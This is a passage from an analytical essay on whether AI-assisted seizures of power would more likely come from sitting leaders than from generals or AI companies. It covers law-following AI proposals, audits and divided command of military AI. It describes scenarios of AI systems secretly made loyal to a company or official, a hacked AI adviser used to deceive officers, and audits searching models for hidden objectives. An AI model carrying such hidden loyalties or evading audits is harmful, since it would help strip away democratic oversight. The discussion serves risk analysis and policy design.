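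Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposes a rehearing. Morse thinks the court will probably grant one, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

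The Pentagon has a serious argument that the elected government should direct the armed forces, not Anthropic, and that a model refusing a task in the middle of an operation could get people killed. The dispute also doesn't show that anyone in the administration was planning a takeover. But how strict "all lawful purposes" is depends on who decides what is lawful, and the Pentagon wanted to make that decision without a supplier's limits.

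The dispute also shows that one company's refusal may achieve little. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and the Pentagon also has contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Developers are therefore in much the same position as officers in a self-coup. A company that refuses alone can lose its contract without preventing anything, but if all the developers refused together, a government would find it much harder to punish or replace them.

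## Is an incumbent takeover the likelier form of AI-assisted entrenchment?

A president who wants AI systems that obey him personally can ask for them openly and write the demand into a government contract, while a general or the head of an AI company would have to hide the same plan. This difference is central to the argument that a sitting leader is more likely than anyone else to use AI to become impossible to remove. The argument is fairly strong when the alternative is a military coup, but weaker when it is a seizure of power by an AI company's leaders, because there is no record of such attempts.

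### The argument and its premises

The argument has five premises:

1. Elected incumbents have been the usual source of democratic breakdown.
2. Incumbents already command the army, the budget and procurement.
3. They can act under colour of law, meaning with the appearance of legal authority.
4. Each step they take is ambiguous enough to delay resistance.
5. AI lowers their need for willing helpers.

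It concludes that AI-assisted entrenchment will most likely be an incumbent takeover.

Elected leaders have caused about four in five democratic breakdowns since the 2000s, which is some evidence that AI-assisted entrenchment is also more likely to come from incumbents. But all of those leaders needed human helpers, and AI might change that, so the pattern may not hold.

An incumbent has an advantage in commanding the army and the budget, although legislatures usually control part of the money. Some purchases also get less scrutiny than others, and Davidson and colleagues give the example of projects run by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. They suggest that a head of state could abuse procurement procedures to build a personal guard of machines. Appointing the buyers of military AI is a further advantage. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that the people who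 buy military AI and set up its software would be better placed than officers in the field to change its loyalties.

An incumbent's biggest advantage is probably the ability to act under colour of law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an American president can issue legal interpretations that bind the whole executive branch. Presidents usually leave this to the attorney general and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Many of the rules that bind the executive are unlikely ever to come before a court, so the president's own lawyers may have the last word on them. No general or company chief executive has a comparable power. Davidson pointed out that even an army of machines loyal only to the president might be legal, although he thinks the US Constitution was clearly meant to limit a president's control of the army.

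Automation is also easy to defend in public. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a US official who told The Washington Post in 2025 that the "end goal" of Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was "replacing the human workforce with machines". Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, also wanted AI to take over some civil servants' work. Such plans can be explained as a way to make government cheaper and faster, and a leader who wanted an obedient bureaucracy would give the same explanation. But this ambiguity only gives such a leader more time, and a leader who moves slowly usually has to face voters before finishing. Most of the finished attempts at aggrandizement that Laebens studied did not end in democratic breakdown.

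The claim about helpers has the least evidence, and it isn't specific to incumbents. AI that replaced soldiers would help a general who had few of them, and would help a company's chief executive who had none even more. The claim therefore supports the view that AI makes takeovers easier in general, but not the view that incumbents would benefit most.

AI could also remove the fear of punishment that restrains human helpers. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop an inmate's medicine. Going without it permanently damages the inmate's eyesight. The inmate can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the inmate might have nobody to sue, because the AI isn't a legal person, the medical staff were deceived, and some American states have almost complete immunity from lawsuits in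 their own courts.

### A military coup or a company takeover?

Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. AI could help plotters overcome these obstacles. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. A few senior officers hack it so that it tells everyone at once that a coup already has broad support. Plotters might also hack the army's machines, which would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of them with the same flaws.

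But the officers would be breaking the law from the start and working against the official chain of command. They would also have to act before the president noticed. If the president already had machines loyal to him, AI would have made a military coup harder.

An AI company starts with better access to the technology than anyone else. Companies have helped overthrow governments a few times, as when an American fruit company helped arrange a coup in a poor country, but Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has staged a coup with its own weapons. He suggests this is because manufacturers needed soldiers to use the weapons and rival suppliers would have had to conspire together. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and there might be only one to three suppliers of the most advanced AI.

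A company would have trouble getting an army to adopt machines that secretly obey the company. It would have to hide the loyalty from its own staff, outside testers and the military. If anyone kept a copy of the model, a testing method invented five years later could expose the plot. Armies also use hundreds of specialised systems, so a loyalty hidden in a company's general-purpose model might not carry over to the drones and vehicles that the model helped design.

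Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, raised another obstacle. A chief executive who has taught an AI system to hide its aims from everyone else has to wonder whether it is hiding other aims from him. Davidson was mostly unconvinced, because the company could keep its best tests secret and use them to check the system. He agreed that the worry might make a company slower to put its AI into the army, and that this delay would make a coup harder.

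A company could also seize power without hidden loyalties. Davidson and colleagues describe one that automates its factories, grows enormously rich, and builds its own drones when the government tries to break it up. Competition lawsuits often take years, which might be too slow to stop it. This scenario requires much greater advances in robotics and manufacturing than a president would need to automate a tax office.

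Davidson doesn't firmly rank the presidential and company routes, saying on AXRP that there are "things on both sides of the ledger". A company's leaders have the best AI by default, but they face a much higher technical hurdle. A president can do everything "in plain sight" and claim a legitimate reason for each step, so there is no secret to discover. Davidson also says that mature democracies have recently looked much less robust against their own leaders than against their armies.

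He puts the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, which he calls "very made up". To explain it, he gives two uncertain steps a 40% chance each, multiplies them to get 16%, and then says the risk might be higher because there is more than one route. He thinks China and Russia are at greater risk of an executive coup, but AI there would mostly strengthen rulers who already face few checks.

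### Would AI change the historical pattern?

Soldiers are reluctant to fire on one another, and companies have no soldiers. If AI removes these human constraints, past breakdowns could be a poor guide to future ones. This is a good objection, especially for fully automated armies. But someone has to decide whom the machines obey, and in a country with civilian control of the military the obvious choice is the head of state. Removing human soldiers would therefore help an incumbent by default, while a general or company would first have to subvert the system. AI might make every route to power easier and still leave the incumbent's the easiest.

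Companies, rather than heads of state, control the leading AI systems. Davidson thinks a government could gain a lot of control over AI if it tried, because it can use contracts, regulation and ultimately force. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that this control has limits, since the government could punish the company but didn't get Claude on the terms it had demanded.

A president who centralises AI development to strengthen his own position may also make it easier for someone else to overthrow him. In another of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, the US government puts all frontier AI under one director. He replaces his researchers with AI, makes every later system secretly loyal to himself, and eventually has combat robots surround the White House.

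Gradual takeovers have usually taken years, while AI capabilities can change in months. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a 40% chance that, once AI can do all AI research, three years' worth of progress will happen in the first four months. An incumbent who was still packing the courts could be overtaken by a company with far better systems. But the speed of AI progress is more of a problem for executive aggrandizement than for incumbents in general, who can also attempt a self-coup. A leader who had already captured the courts when such systems arrived would have fewer steps left to take, and fast progress would leave his opponents less time before the next election.

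Courts, journalists and opposition parties will have AI too. They could use it to read all of a government's bills together and look for dangerous combinations, such as the ones in Hungary's constitution and electoral law. Davidson replies that AI can advise an opposition party but doesn't give it authority, since the party can't load its AI onto the army's robots or have it sign an agency's decisions. He is right about offices that the leader already controls. But to gain control of the rest, the leader usually has to win elections, votes in parliament and court cases, and his opponents' AI could help them defeat him there. This is probably the best reason to doubt that AI will favour incumbents overall.

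The base rate is also a problem because most democracies that broke down were poorer or younger than the United States, the country at the frontier of AI development. If Svolik is right that only the risk of a coup clearly falls as a democracy ages, the president should account for an even larger share of the danger relative to the army in an old democracy. This comparison doesn't cover AI companies, because the countries in Svolik's data had none comparable to today's.

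### How much would the odds have to change?

A simple calculation shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose that 100 democracies have broken down, 80 through incumbent takeovers, 19 through military coups and one through a company takeover. The 80 follows Svolik's share for recent decades. The company takeover is invented so that the chance of one isn't zero. The numbers of attempts and success rates below are also assumptions, and the number of attempts stays fixed.

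| Route | Attempts | Without advanced AI | AI mainly helps incumbents | AI mainly helps their rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent takeover | 200 | 40% succeed: 80 breakdowns | 60% succeed: 120 (85% of breakdowns) | 40% succeed: 80 (65%) |
| Military coup | 38 | 50% succeed: 19 breakdowns | 50% succeed: 19 (13%) | 90% succeed: 34 (28%) |
| Company takeover | 10 | 10% succeed: 1 breakdown | 30% succeed: 3 (2%) | 90% succeed: 9 (7%) |

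Even if AI makes a company takeover nine times as likely to succeed, incumbents still cause about two thirds of the breakdowns, because far more incumbents than companies try to take over. The incumbents' share falls to 48% if AI also helps courts and opposition parties so much that only 20% of incumbents succeed.

The result depends heavily on the number of attempts. With a 90% success rate, company leaders would need about 89 attempts, rather than ten, to cause as many breakdowns as incumbents do when 40% of them succeed. Attempts could well increase, since Zhu found that soldiers try more coups when they expect to succeed, and company leaders who saw a 90% chance of success might also try more often.

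The calculation also pools many countries, most of which have no leading AI company. The United States has one president and several heads of such companies. If a president and a company's leaders were equally likely to attempt a takeover, only their chances of success would matter, which nobody knows. The case for expecting an incumbent takeover is therefore weaker for the United States, where a company takeover is most plausible, than for democracies in general.

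### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law require AI agents in sensitive government jobs to refuse illegal orders. A law-following agent would work loyally for the person in charge of it, but only within the law. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would hurt its boss more than it helped.

Requiring AI agents to obey the law matters most for governments because lawsuits and prosecutions are a weak check on them. Officials have legal immunities, the state often pays their damages, and a president can pardon them. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter et al., 2026) reports that few participants disputed that lawsuits and prosecutions would deter a government's AI agents less than its human ones. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025)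 argues that governments should verify that AI agents will obey the law before giving them any power.

This would be hard even under a well-meaning government. In 2025, O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged that existing training methods couldn't guarantee that an advanced AI agent would obey the law. Their proposal would also give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) critically examines that idea.

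An incumbent who controls the legislature can get around an AI system that follows the law by changing the law, and one who doesn't can try to control how the law is interpreted. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require government AI to refuse an order that the president had officially interpreted as legal. If Congress couldn't, the president's lawyers could prevent many of the refusals by writing a memo that interprets the orders as legal.

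AI systems could instead act on a prediction of how a court would rule. O'Keefe and colleagues add that the prediction must ignore the chance of bribing a judge or getting a pardon. The approach works only while the courts are independent. In Chávez's Venezuela, an accurate prediction would have been that the government always wins. Davidson suggests having the AI predict what the Supreme Court would decide if its judges acted in good faith. That would help if the judges joined a coup, but it would also let the AI, or the people who trained it, decide which judges to trust.

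Automation would also make each judge more powerful. If one district judge could change how every law-following AI system interpreted a law, a president would have a strong reason to steer the case to a friendly judge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. This would make it harder to pick a judge, but it would help less if the president had appointed most of the country's judges.

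O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest AI chips that would run only agents certified as law-following, and a law requiring the government to use those chips. An incumbent could respond by appointing the certifiers, much as Chávez's assembly chose Venezuela's electoral council. He could also argue that the tests were holding the country back. O'Keefe and colleagues say slower adoption of AI in government is perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal, and this objection would sound more convincing during a war.

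AI that strictly obeyed the law could even protect an already entrenched leader. On the podcast AXRP, Filan pointed out that the United States began with an illegal rebellion, and Davidson agreed that AI loyal to the letter of the law might lock in too much. If AI police had strictly enforced the law in Kyiv in 2014, Yanukovych might have stayed in power.

### Audits, several suppliers and shared access

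Audits look for loyalties that a developer has hidden in an AI system. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which teams of researchers searched a model for a hidden objective. A team that could only question the model failed to find it, while teams with access to the training data succeeded. Auditors therefore need extensive access, ideally to the model's code and development records.

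Audits are much more useful against a company than against a president, because a president can demand loyalty openly. An auditor who found that an army's robots obeyed the president above everyone else might only confirm that they met the contract. An incumbent could also choose the auditors or classify their findings. The results might even help him, since he could use a test of which systems would refuse an illegal order to decide which ones to replace. Good audits could therefore make company takeovers rarer without preventing a president's.

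Buying AI from several independent suppliers has a similar weakness. Davidson suggests that one company's system could control a military robot while another's could shut it down. The two systems could also check each other for hidden loyalties. This would make it much harder for either company to seize power alone, unless both systems came from the same underlying model. But if the president wrote both contracts, he could require both systems to obey him. He could also drop a supplier that refused, as the US government did with Anthropic.

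An incumbent would find it harder to get around a rule that divided command of military AI. Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that some orders should need approval from several senior officials, possibly with a judge able to veto them. A president who could appoint all of these people would eventually defeat this rule too, but he would need time, and any of them could refuse or go to the press. The rule would restore some of the need for human cooperation that automation removes.

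Sharing advanced AI with legislatures and courts would reduce a president's advantage in strategy and legal analysis. Davidson and colleagues would prefer to give the public access to these capabilities. If that isn't possible, they would share them with auditors, oversight bodies and both the executive and the legislature. Congress could use them to examine a budget or test a military system for itself. A president could cut the funding for this access or restrict it on security grounds.

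Giving the legislature as a whole access would achieve little if the leader's party controlled it. An opposition as weak as Hungary's was after 2010 would need its own access, as would journalists and civil society groups.

Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but they still expect the safeguards to help, partly because some leaders will seize power only if they get an easy opportunity. They also argue that a government can't change a supplier's terms of service by itself. That is true of an existing contract, but a government can put heavy pressure on the supplier or find another one. A legislature could better protect the safeguards by writing them into law, but it would have to do so before the leader controlled a majority, or persuade his own party to limit his power.
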